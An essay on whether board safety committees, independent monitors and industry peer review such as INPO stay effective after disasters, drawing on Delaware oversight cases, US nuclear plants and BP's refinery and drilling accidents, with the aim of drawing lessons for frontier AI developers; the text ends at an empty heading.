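# Whether board safety reforms last after a disaster, and what the record implies for AI developers

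## What boards do about safety, and how to tell whether a reform has lasted

Board safety oversight means that a company's directors check how its managers control dangers to workers, customers and the public. It matters most where a single failure can kill many people, as in nuclear power, oil refining, mining and aviation. After a disaster in one of these industries, the company often creates a board safety committee, appoints directors with technical experience, or accepts an outside monitor. It is hard to tell whether such a reform still works ten years later, because a committee can keep meeting after it has stopped making any difference. The question also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they could adopt the same arrangements before a disaster.

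### The board and what reaches it

Shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise the company on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay and approves the largest decisions, but it does not run the business from day to day. Some directors are also managers at the company. The others, called non-executive directors, typically have careers elsewhere and learn about the company mainly from board papers. Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. A board safety committee oversees how management controls safety risks.

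Very few of the decisions that make a plant safe or dangerous come before the directors. *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), a Delaware ruling that still shapes what directors must oversee, gives examples of decisions that legally need a board's approval: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the choice and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees deeper in the organisation decide nearly everything else, including which worn pipes to replace this year.

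A director's picture of safety therefore comes mostly from managers, who choose what to report. They can report a great deal. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described what Boeing's directors received after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The full board met at least every other month and discussed airplane safety each time, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers gave that committee a list of known risks and the progress on each, accounts of recent incidents and their causes, updates on a channel for employees to raise concerns, and figures on rework (repairs to earlier defects). They aimed to tell directors about a significant incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. Despite this reporting, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in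 January 2024.

### Auditors, monitors and regulators

Directors can get information from auditors as well as managers. An internal auditor is an employee who checks whether the company follows its own rules, and who usually reports to a board committee as well as to management. Internal auditors know the company well but depend on it for their pay. Many boards also use an outside firm. Neither is sure to find every problem. Caremark, the health-care company in Allen's case, had an internal audit plan and employed the accountants Price Waterhouse. In February 1993 the board's ethics committee reviewed a Price Waterhouse report that found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. Eighteen months later a federal grand jury indicted Caremark over payments to a doctor that had continued through 1993.

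An independent monitor is an outside person or firm that checks whether a company carries out the reforms it has promised and reports on its progress. A court, a government agency or the company itself may appoint the monitor. The monitor's mandate sets what the monitor may examine, whom the monitor reports to, what the monitor can require, and how long the monitor serves. For example, the panel that reviewed BP's refineries in 2007 recommended a monitor who would report to BP's board for five years, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. A monitor with that mandate could tell the directors that managers had missed a deadline, but would have no power under it to shut a refinery.

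Regulators can have that power. A regulator is a public agency whose authority comes from statute, covers every company in the industry and does not expire when one company's reforms are complete. Here, "regulatory pressure" means a regulator's credible power to stop, limit or penalise a company's operations. But inspectors mostly deal with managers, and their findings may not reach the board. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream, observed that routine regulatory requirements are "not typically directed at the board". From 2009, federal and state inspectors had found dripping condensation, dirty equipment and other faults at the plants of Blue Bell Creameries. The shareholder's complaint alleged that the directors did not know about these findings, although the managers did.

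### Process safety and personal safety

What managers report also depends on what they measure. Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, and companies usually measure it by injury rates. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions. It covers equipment design, pipe inspection, alarm testing, and pressure and temperature control.

Common injuries and major accidents have different causes, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other. Handrails, gloves and driving rules prevent common injuries, which happen often enough that a manager who enforces the rules may see the rate drop within a year. Corrosion inside a pipe injures nobody until the pipe bursts. A plant that puts off its inspections can report fewer injuries every year while its pipe walls get thinner, and directors who see only the injury rate will take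 the trend as good news. BP made this mistake before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. The review panel found that the company had read improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. Meanwhile, critical pipes were thinning and equipment tests were overdue, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

A board can ask for better safety data. After the Macondo blowout of 2010, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, wrote guidance for the directors of offshore oil and gas companies. The guidance distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, such as overdue inspections and audits, which can show a weakness beforehand. It also recommends that at least one director have the education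 and experience to assess process safety information, and that a "board champion" raise the subject at every meeting. The CSB cannot enforce these recommendations. The offshore regulator declined to issue such guidance because it believed it lacked the authority. The CSB also cited an industry report that ranked process safety among the subjects boards discuss least.

### The legal duty of oversight

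Delaware law sets the minimum standard for boards at most large American companies, because about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Shareholders who believe directors neglected a danger can go to court there with a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors.

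Until the 1990s such a suit had little legal basis. The Delaware Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that decision narrowly in the Caremark ruling, writing that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings timely and accurate information to them and to senior managers. But he set a very demanding test for liability. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the necessary lack of good faith. He thought this test probably benefited shareholders, since it made qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

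The Caremark settlement is also an early example of how little a new committee can add. The company already had a working committee on compliance when it agreed to set up a new one, made up of four directors, two of them from outside management, who would meet at least four times a year. Allen approved the settlement but found the changes not very significant.

Twenty-three years later the ice cream case gave the duty more force. Three people died in Blue Bell's listeria outbreak of 2015. The company's laboratory tests had come back positive ten times in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings mention sanitation only once, when a manager reported that an outside audit "went well". The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report bad results to it. A lower court had dismissed the suit because it found that the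 shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked, which is not a valid claim. Strine and the other justices reversed. They agreed that effectiveness was not the issue, but held that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring a risk that was "mission critical" to a company with one product.

That decision let a case go forward without finding anyone liable. Several later suits also survived dismissal and then settled, including one against directors of the drug distributor Cencora for $111 million and one against Meta's leaders for $190 million. Insurers have often paid for such settlements, as Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) explained, and this is partly why no oversight claim had gone to trial before Blue Bell's in early 2026. When that trial ended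 in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as still highly probable, despite testimony that had surprised the court.

After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors survived a motion to dismiss because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular safety reporting. Zurn dismissed similar claims over the door plug accident in August 2026. By then the board had a safety committee and plenty of safety reports. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that a warning counts as a red flag only if it reached the directors, clearly signalled illegality or impending disaster, was closely connected to the harm that followed, and was consciously disregarded. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, pointed out that even gross negligence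 is not enough for liability, because directors must know that they are failing in their duty. Both firms wrote to reassure company directors and praised careful record-keeping as a defence, but their accounts of the legal standard follow the ruling closely.

How the duty applies to AI is unsettled. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

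### Form, function and outcome

A judge in an oversight case considers whether directors acted in bad faith. Judging whether a reform worked requires a different standard, because directors can act in good faith on a committee that achieves nothing. Three questions can be used to assess reforms at every company.

The question of form is whether the committee or monitor still exists and still meets. Company filings and committee charters usually settle it.

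A board's safety committee is functioning if its members hear bad news and change decisions because of it. The evidence might be a delayed restart, a repair budget that grew after a committee meeting, or a production target that directors cut. Minutes are less helpful because lawyers advise boards to record their attention to risk with a future lawsuit in mind, so thorough minutes may reflect good oversight or good legal advice.

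The outcome is whether another serious failure followed, and whether it fell within the body's mandate. Boeing's door plug accident counts, even though it involved poor manufacturing and the earlier 737 MAX crashes involved software design. The company's committee was responsible for the safe design, manufacture and production of its aircraft.

A safety committee can keep meeting after it has stopped overseeing safety effectively. In a hypothetical example, a chemical maker creates a committee of three non-executive directors after a tank fire. In its first year, the committee receives a list of 40 overdue inspections, questions the plant manager about it and delays the restart of one unit until the work is complete. Five years later, the committee still meets every quarter, but the head of operations now prepares its papers. They open with the injury rate, which has fallen by a third. Somebody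 moved the list of inspections to an appendix to save time and later dropped it. There are now 140 overdue inspections, and the directors accept the report without asking about them.

The committee has decayed into formality, the state in which a committee or monitor still exists and meets but no longer learns bad news or changes decisions. The company's filings don't show this, because the charter and number of meetings are unchanged and attendance is full. No second fire has happened yet, so the accident record doesn't show it either.

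### Two biases in the evidence

Companies that fail twice attract far more study than companies that do not. A second disaster brings investigators, journalists and lawsuits, which expose the board's papers. Much of what outsiders know about the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing comes from documents that shareholders obtained to sue. If a committee prevents an explosion, nobody sues and few people read its minutes. A collection of well-documented cases will therefore contain too many failures to show what share of all reforms fail, though it can still show how they fail.

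The other bias favours the reforms. Where serious accidents are rare, a decade without one is only weak evidence that a reform works. Suppose a company has a serious accident every 30 years on average. Even if its new safety committee does nothing, it has about a 72 percent chance of going ten years without one. If the committee halves the risk, the chance rises to about 85 percent. An observer who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would, after ten years without an accident, put the probability that the committee works at only 54 percent. An accident during the decade would change the observer's estimate more, lowering it to about 35 percent, but that would still be far from proof that the committee had failed.

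## US nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

The longest-running reform of this kind followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Another company had come close to a similar accident in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and suffered little damage. On March 28, 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there did not know about the Ohio incident and made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

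Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants and shares the lessons of each incident among them. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The commission, a federal agency, licenses reactors and enforces the legal minimum, while INPO grades plants against higher standards that the utilities help to write. In early 2025 INPO had 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and some 375 staff, many of them on loan from utilities. Its mandate covers the whole industry and has no end date, unlike that of a monitor at a single company.

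### How INPO inspects and grades

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, with 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing. The teams include peers from other utilities, so an experienced maintenance supervisor may judge another supervisor's work. They watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance, training and fire protection, and assess the managers. Between visits, INPO staff analyse data from every plant for signs of decline.

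The team then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the ratings to a 1983 workshop for chief executives, who wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared. INPO tells the utility's chief executive the rating in person at an exit meeting, and often shares the team's more intuitive concerns about problems that have not yet affected performance.

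Chief executives also meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on INPO's plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, described how this affected what he knew about his company's plants. Its utilities ran dozens, but he said he was always clear about what was happening at the two reactors of the Cook nuclear station and less clear about two coal-fired units in Ohio.

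A poor rating costs a utility money and hurts its reputation. INPO shares its evaluation reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own collectively, and the results affect members' premiums. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would limit its ability to get insurance. INPO had not suspended any member by 2007, but in its first 15 years it used milder pressure to persuade some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

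INPO cannot order a reactor to shut down, but the NRC can. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. A utility that ignores its peers therefore still faces a regulator that can stop its income by shutting down its reactors.

### Review committees inside the utilities

Utilities also review themselves. At the plant, a committee of department heads typically examines proposed changes to equipment and procedures, looks into incidents and advises the plant manager. A second committee, often called a nuclear safety review board, takes a wider view. Its members usually include company executives from outside the plant and experienced people from other utilities or consulting firms, much as TEPCO later brought in foreign nuclear experts. It reports to the executive in charge of the nuclear business. Some utilities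 also have a committee of the board of directors that oversees nuclear operations.

The first two committees report to management, so directors hear their conclusions only if an executive passes them on or a director asks. INPO briefs utility boards on how their plants compare with the rest of the industry, but only by invitation. Directors can use these briefings to check what managers and the company's own reviewers tell them. INPO also teaches courses for corporate directors through Emory University's business school, as INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

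### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence that the plant was declining. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The next evaluation, in October 1986, improved the rating to 4. NRC inspectors were also complaining about management, and in November 1986 the NRC's chairman told the chief executive so in a private meeting.

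Neither body had discovered that operators were sleeping on the night shift. On March 24, 1987, an NRC regional office was told that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later the agency ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive over at least five months, and their supervisors either condoned it or should have known.

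INPO reached the directors only at this point, when a special committee of the utility's board asked for a briefing. In August 1987 Pate told the committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed, so any improvements were unlikely to last. In January 1988 Pate set out the whole history in a confidential letter to the committee's chairman. Austin (1988), writing for the utility, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

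The letter shows that even INPO struggled to get a straight answer. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had traced the trouble to the plant and cleared head office. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate the opposite, and said the firm had told the company's top two executives so weeks before. When INPO presented more bad findings in October, the chief executive asked why its team was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. By then the plant's rating was back at 5. In December executives resisted letting INPO see the company's internal investigation, which consisted of seven inches of interview records with no written analysis. The records included an account of a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

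In the covering letter to the NRC, Austin wrote that management accepted full responsibility, though he thought Pate had raised no new substantive issues. Both Austin and the chief executive left their posts in 1988. The company had begun to hire nuclear managers from outside and had put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site. In August 1988 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million penalty in its *Order and Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988). The commissioners allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

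INPO's rating was right more than a year before the shutdown, but INPO gave it to the executives who were the problem. The procedure allowed INPO to bypass them and go to the board, but in Pate's chronology it did so only after the NRC had acted, and at the directors' request. The company probably would not have replaced its leadership while both reactors were still earning money.

Security officers at Peach Bottom were later caught sleeping on duty, as operators had been in 1987, though a different company, Exelon, now ran the plant. In February 2008 the NRC issued a low-level finding and no fine. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, mocked the leniency in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, but it also distinguished this case from the earlier one, in which the operators had slept deliberately and managers had tolerated it.

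### Millstone

The NRC required outside oversight of Northeast Utilities before the company could restart its Millstone plant in Connecticut. Employees had complained for years that managers ignored or punished people who raised safety concerns, including about the handling of spent fuel. All three reactors were idle by the spring of 1996, and the NRC decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners.

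In August 1996 an NRC order required independent contractors to check that the company had found and corrected the places where the plant no longer matched its licensed design. A second order, in October, required an NRC-approved independent third party to oversee how the company dealt with employees' safety concerns. Little Harbor Consultants, which took on this oversight, interviewed workers, tracked how managers handled complaints, and presented its findings to the company and the NRC at public meetings. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the owner permanently retired the oldest.

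Northeast Utilities had been an INPO member throughout the years of complaints, so peer review had not been enough. Like INPO, Little Harbor could not start or stop a reactor, but it reported directly to the agency that could. Every month of delay was expensive, so managers had a strong reason to fix what Little Harbor found. The arrangement was designed to be temporary, and Northeast Utilities sold the plant in 2001, so it is hard to say how long the change in the utility's own management would have lasted.

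### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle on top of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole in the vessel head, the heavy steel lid that holds in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten away more than six inches of steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, about a third of an inch thick, to hold in the water. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

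This had taken years, and the signs included rust-coloured deposits on the head and clogged filters in the building's radiation monitors, which staff kept having to change. The hazard was not new. INPO's 2007 report dates notable leaks of borated water, some of which corroded reactor components, back to the early 1980s.

Davis-Besse had review committees at the plant and at company level, and both INPO and the NRC had regarded it as a good performer. INPO has not published the plant's rating, but it cannot have been a 5, the lowest, because according to INPO no station had received one for over a decade by 2007. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for a nozzle inspection, but then accepted the owner's proposal to keep running until mid-February.

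These reviewers added less protection than they seemed to, because they depended heavily on the same people for information. Plant staff wrote the reports that the committees read, and some of those reports described the vessel head as cleaner and better inspected than it was. Even a careful reader would have been misled, so someone had to inspect the metal itself. Executives at Peach Bottom had rejected bad news, whereas much of the bad news at Davis-Besse never reached the reviewers in a form that alarmed them.

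The industry responded quickly to the corrosion at Davis-Besse. INPO published a report on it in 2002, and every American nuclear station carried out the report's recommendations. Managers and supervisors had to discuss the case, periodically assess how seriously their organisation took nuclear safety, and resolve any abnormal plant condition they could not readily explain. In 2003 INPO began inspection visits focused on leaks and corrosion in reactors of the same type. Davis-Besse stayed shut until March 2004.

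### What the performance figures can show

American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant produced more than 91 percent of its maximum, and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their former level. At the end of 2024 the median output was above 93 percent, on a slightly different measure. Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO and the utilities took steps to reduce them.

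Some of these figures, such as output and industrial accident rates, are weak measures of the risk of a meltdown. Like the injury rates that BP mistakenly relied on, they can improve while a rare hazard grows. The reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse was corroding during the years when the figures improved fastest.

The accident record is better evidence because it covers a whole industry. About 100 US reactors have operated for more than 45 years since Three Mile Island without another core melting, whereas ten years without an accident at a single company would show very little. If the chance of a core melting had been one in 1,000 per reactor per year, we would expect four or five such accidents over that period, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 1 percent. The true risk was therefore probably lower.

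INPO's share of the credit is much harder to determine because every utility joined, leaving no American plants outside the system for comparison. After the accident, the NRC also tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency planning. Electricity deregulation in the 1990s let many owners keep the profit from extra output, which gave them a commercial reason to avoid breakdowns. Larger companies bought plants from small utilities with little nuclear experience, and several weak plants closed, which raised the average performance of the rest. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's influence and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports INPO's claim to have improved reliability, but its effect on the chance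 of a major accident remains a matter of judgment.

### Rees's account and the objections

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, gives the fullest explanation of why competing companies submit to inspection by one another. It draws on well over one hundred interviews and describes the state of nuclear safety before 1979 as appalling. As the title suggests, an accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against every utility, so each has a stake in how the worst one behaves. Rees called the resulting system of peer inspection "communitarian regulation". Executives respond to it partly because the people judging them are peers whose respect they want and who know enough to see through excuses. Anyone who proposes an INPO for AI has to ask whether an accident at one AI developer would harm the others as much.

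The most persistent objection to INPO is its secrecy. INPO does not publish its plant ratings, and its members must not pass its reports to outsiders and try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly only because they know the information will stay private. This is plausible, but the secrecy means the public must take the system's success largely on trust. Outsiders can examine INPO's conduct at Peach Bottom because the utility sent Pate's letter to the NRC, whose copy bears a Freedom of Information Act stamp. When the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, sued for other INPO reports in the NRC's files, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them.

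INPO also answers to the companies it grades. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member utilities. It also has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry. Place told Gallier that the utility executives expect INPO to be demanding. INPO was demanding at Peach Bottom, but outsiders can't check how often it has softened a rating.

A good private inspector can also give a public regulator a reason to do less. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) reports that in the mid-1980s the industry fended off NRC inspections of plant management, and the agency deferred to INPO. Peach Bottom declined during those years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits NRC interventions with restoring a healthy safety culture at several plants, though it judges the agency's own culture to be as bad as theirs had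 been, if not worse.

Peach Bottom and Millstone suggest that peer pressure works best on companies that already care what their peers think, and that the others needed a regulator with the power to keep their reactors shut down. INPO did persuade some plants to shut down without an order, which is evidence against this view, but public accounts seldom name those plants, so it is difficult to tell how serious their problems were or what else was pushing the companies to agree.

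### The system in 2025 and 2026

The industry entered 2026 in good condition by the usual measures. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its best performance category for 2025. INPO put just under 70 percent of the stations it follows, including some abroad, in the group that needs the least attention, and it aims to have 90 percent there by 2030. The two scales measure different things, but only INPO's still distinguishes good performers from very good ones, because the NRC's puts nearly every reactor in the top category.

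The NRC, meanwhile, is shifting resources from oversight to licensing at the White House's direction. In June 2025 its staff proposed changes to reactor inspections that they said would make oversight more efficient and focus it on the most important safety matters. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may well be right about that, but utilities have heeded INPO's findings partly because they could expect trouble from the NRC if they didn't. Fewer inspections could weaken that threat.

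New companies are also testing whether INPO membership is voluntary in practice. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. Some of the start-ups plan to own and run their reactors, but few have experienced the gains in reliability that keep the older utilities loyal. Insurers may eventually push the start-ups to join, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know what oversight the NRC would require of small commercial reactors.

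## BP after Texas City and after Deepwater Horizon

INPO covers every American nuclear plant and has no end date. The oil company BP twice accepted much narrower outside oversight, each time for a fixed term. After an explosion in 2005, it appointed a monitor for its US refineries. After a blowout in 2010, it agreed in settlements with the US government to monitors and auditors, who dealt mainly with drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and with business ethics. The blowout happened while the refinery monitor was still at work, so BP's record is evidence of how much of a company such a reform covers, as well as how long it lasts.

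### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. They overfilled a distillation tower, and the liquid ran into a drum that vented into the open air. Almost a tanker truck's worth of fuel rained onto the site in less than two minutes and then ignited. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead had been in or near work trailers that stood too close to the unit, as the chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) told Congress two years later (Merritt (2007), in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*).

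The CSB traced the accident to decisions by BP's senior leadership. BP's chief executive had ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending soon after the company took over Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. In 2004 executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25 percent, although at least one executive director had seen safety audits showing that low investment left Texas City at risk of a major accident. On the day of the explosion, six key alarms, instruments and controls were not working. Safety counted for 10 percent in managers' pay plans and was measured only by the injury rate. The refinery had also had nine plant managers since 1997, so employees had learned to expect any new initiative to be short-lived.

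BP had little to fear from its regulator, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had never carried out a comprehensive planned inspection of process safety at the refinery. Merritt said that ten workers died there in the 20 years before the explosion and that OSHA collected $77,860 in fines over the same period. The NRC's order to shut Peach Bottom had cost that plant's owner thousands of times as much.

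### The Baker Panel and its monitor

Two more accidents at the refinery in the summer of 2005 forced people nearby to take shelter. That August the CSB called on BP to have an independent panel examine safety culture and oversight at all five of its US refineries. This was the CSB's first urgent recommendation, according to *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, had 11 members. They included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, a professor of system safety, a union official who monitored refinery safety, and L. Duane Wilson, a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips.

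The panel reported in January 2007. It found that BP had misread falling injury rates. Its other main criticism of the board was that the directors, though they monitored process safety, relied on what corporate managers presented to them. The panel saw a "substantial gulf" between how the safety systems performed and how the company thought they performed. It also warned of complacency, writing that "people can forget to be afraid" after a long period without an accident.

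Most of the ten recommendations were for managers, and included better support for the people running the refineries, a system of process safety audits, and a set of leading and lagging indicators. The ninth was that the board should both monitor the changes itself and engage the five-year monitor, who would report annually, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. BP said it would implement all ten. John Browne, the departing chief executive, said the company had been acting on many of them "for a year or more", according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*.

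Before the explosion, BP's board had a committee on ethics and the environment that also monitored safety, but no director had specific responsibility for safety or a background in refining. In 2006 the board reconstituted the committee as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC). In May 2007 the board appointed Wilson as the independent monitor, titled "independent expert". He reported to the SEEAC's chairman, and the committee was to publish a report based on his assessment, according to Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007).

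This gave Wilson a more direct route to the directors than the reviewers at Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom had. He knew the recommendations well because he had helped write them. But his job was to track how five refineries carried them out, and he had no authority to give managers orders.

After hiring Wilson, BP also began sending the directors on the SEEAC a quarterly report on process safety, known as the Orange Book. This was an improvement on a single injury rate. BP told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that its quarterly figures covered fires and explosions, leaks of flammable gas, oil spills, overdue inspections and tests, and progress on a new company-wide management system.

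### What OSHA found in 2009

In 2005 BP promised OSHA that it would correct a long list of faults at the Texas City refinery by September 22, 2009. That month OSHA sent the company an eight-page letter about work still to be done. Claims Journal (2009) reported that 138 checks of pipe thickness had been overdue at the end of March on one crude distillation unit, which accounted for more than half of the refinery's capacity. The Baker Panel had criticised the neglect of such checks two years earlier. BP replied that it was working with OSHA to resolve the matter.

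In October OSHA proposed penalties of $87.43 million, according to its *Timeline of Events*. Inspectors had found 439 wilful violations and given most or all of them the highest score for gravity. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million, the largest penalty in OSHA's history, for failing to fix problems it had promised to fix. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concludes that "little changed" in how BP managed Texas City after the explosion.

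That judgment is probably too harsh. BP reported that major incidents in its refining business fell by 90 percent between 2005 and 2009. The CSB pointed out that BP did not say how many incidents there had been. Still, incidents could have fallen sharply even while many repairs remained unfinished. BP was on probation for an environmental crime connected with the explosion, and victims' lawyers argued that it was breaking the terms by blocking independent audits and neglecting equipment. Federal prosecutors disagreed, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Prosecutors say BP is living up to safety standards*.

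Three workers died in accidents at Texas City between June 2007 and October 2008, during Wilson's first year and a half. One was electrocuted while working on a light, and a front-end loader crushed another against a guard rail. Only the remaining death, in January 2008, was clearly a process safety failure. The top of a large steel filter housing blew off and killed a supervisor in a unit across the road from the site of the 2005 explosion.

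Wilson may have known about much of what OSHA found. He could tell the SEEAC that progress was slow, and the committee could press the chief executive, but neither Wilson's appointment nor the Orange Book made delay expensive for the refinery. OSHA could do that once its inspectors finally examined the site. If the Orange Book already included overdue inspections by 2009, the directors had some information about the backlog, which persisted anyway.

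### A blowout outside the monitor's mandate

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean, was preparing to seal BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for later use. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died, the rig sank, and the well released a huge amount of oil into the Gulf.

Wilson was almost three years into his appointment, but his mandate covered only the refineries. Drilling belonged to a different division, Exploration and Production. The CSB had asked for a panel on refineries because a refinery had exploded, the panel had written recommendations for refineries, and the board had hired Wilson to track progress on them. Each step was reasonable, but together they produced a monitor only for the part of the business where the last disaster had happened. The mandate of PG&E's court-appointed monitor later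 had a similar gap.

BP had good evidence in 2007 that its problems extended beyond refining. In 2006, corroded pipelines run by Exploration and Production had spilled oil twice at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and BP hired the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton to find out why. Eight days after BP announced Wilson's appointment, Merritt told Congress that there were "striking similarities" between the consultants' findings and the CSB's. In Alaska, too, managers had worked to budgets set from above, and auditors' warnings had gone unanswered. The injury rate was the only explicit safety target in managers' performance contracts. Merritt had not investigated the spills and was relying on the report BP had commissioned.

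BP tried to extend its reforms beyond the refineries. *Cheddar or Swiss?* (Broadribb, Boyle and Tanzi, 2009), a conference paper with a BP co-author, described changes that went further than the panel had asked and applied to the company worldwide. The most important was the Operating Management System, a common set of rules for running every site and assessing its risks. By the end of 2009, all of BP's refineries and 47 of the 54 sites in Exploration and Production used it. Tony Hayward, who had succeeded Browne as chief executive, expected the rest to follow in 2010.

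The system reached the Gulf too late to help at Macondo. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, its introduction lagged behind the planning and drilling of the well, and BP did not apply its own process for assessing the risk of a major accident at the well. In 2008 BP's drilling managers considered a detailed plan for dividing responsibility for safety barriers between the company and its contractors, but BP did not carry it out. Refinery managers knew that an outsider, Wilson, would report on their progress to a director, but BP had no one in that role for its drilling managers.

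It is far from certain that a wider mandate would have prevented the blowout. Within a few hours, the crew misread a pressure test and missed signs of gas, and a monitor who reports once a year could not have corrected them. But a monitor for drilling could have told the SEEAC in 2009 that crews in the Gulf were working on difficult wells without the company's new risk assessments. The directors could then have delayed the well or ordered the assessment.

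### What the directors saw before the blowout

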